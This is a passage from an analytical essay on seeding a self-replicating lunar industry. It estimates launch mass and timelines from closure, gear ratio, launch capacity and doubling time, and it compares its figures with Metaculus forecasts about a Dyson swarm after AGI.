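Growing launch capacity also can't make up for low closure in the long run, because an industry that needs parts from Earth can't keep growing faster than the deliveries do. If the lunar industry in the right-hand column could double every six months instead of every year, it would reach a million tonnes in 6 years at full closure but in 8.1 years at 96 percent. By then its growth would have slowed to match the growth in launch capacity.

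Launching a complete million-tonne colony without first sending a seed would mean lifting 4 million tonnes. If launch capacity doubles every year from 2,900 tonnes, this would take 9.9 years and every rocket in the world. A small seed followed by regular deliveries would produce a colony of that size in about the same time with a seventh of the rockets. So even if Earth's industry multiplies first, it seems better to send a small seed early, provided it works.

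### What forecasters expect

In July 2024 a user of the forecasting site Metaculus posted the question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024). The forecast was 1 percent in late 2024, from 37 forecasters, and 0.3 percent in November 2025, from 46.

Other forecasts on the site may explain why the number is so low. Forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI, fast enough to double in just under ten years. They expect world energy use to be about 422,000 terawatt-hours by then, a little more than twice today's. Both figures are far below what Davidson and Hadshar or Binder consider possible. Forecasters on the site also expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after a weak form of AGI, so they seem to expect AI to improve quickly but doubt that physical industry will grow at a similar speed.

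The forecast deserves some weight as a check on people who think a lot about Dyson swarms. But few people answered, and they had little reason to work out whether the right answer was 0.3 percent or 3 percent. We also can't infer much from it about the first shipment. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would weigh only 3,200 tonnes after five years, far too little for a Dyson swarm. If it doubled every month, it would in theory reach about a third of Mercury's mass in the same time. The forecast therefore mostly implies that doubling times of a few months are unlikely so soon after AGI, and someone who expects yearly doubling could agree with it.

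### Which inputs change the answer most

The last comparison changes one input at a time from a starting case. In that case, a 100-tonne seed with 99 percent closure doubles every year until it weighs a million tonnes. The gear ratio is 4, and the project can launch 4,000 tonnes a year to low Earth orbit, somewhat more than the world does now. The project must launch 40,400 tonnes from Earth and takes 19 years, with rockets carrying only the parts that the Moon cannot make.

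| Input | Range | Earth-launched mass (tonnes) | Time after landing (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final size | 100,000 to 10 million tonnes | 4,400 to 400,000 | 10 to 109 |
| Closure | 99.9% to 96% | 4,400 to 160,000 | 13 to 47 |
| Gear ratio | 2.2 to 16 | 22,000 to 162,000 | 15 to 47 |
| Launch capacity | 40,000 to 400 tonnes a year | No change | 13 to 106 |
| Doubling time | 1 month to 5 years | No change | 11 to 67 |
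| Seed mass | 12 to 3,000 tonnes | 40,000 to 52,000 | 22 to 14 |

The ranking depends on the ranges, which are partly a matter of judgement, but seed mass would still rank last unless the ranges were very different. Making the seed 250 times heavier raises the launched mass by less than a third and saves eight years of growth, though launching the heavier seed would take up about three of those years.

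Final size has the largest effect on the tonnage, but planners can choose it. Closure is the most important unknown, because nobody has run a factory on lunar material and measured its closure. Launch capacity and doubling time affect the timetable at least as much, and they partly substitute for each other. Monthly doubling saves only eight or nine years in this example because the industry soon has to wait for parts.

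If the seed has full closure from the day it lands, the ranking changes completely and the seed's mass matters most. The seed then needs no imports, so launch capacity matters only until the seed is on its way, and the launched mass is the seed's mass times the gear ratio. A seed of 12 to 3,000 tonnes requires launching 48 to 12,000 tonnes, and the seed's mass is hardest to estimate in this case.
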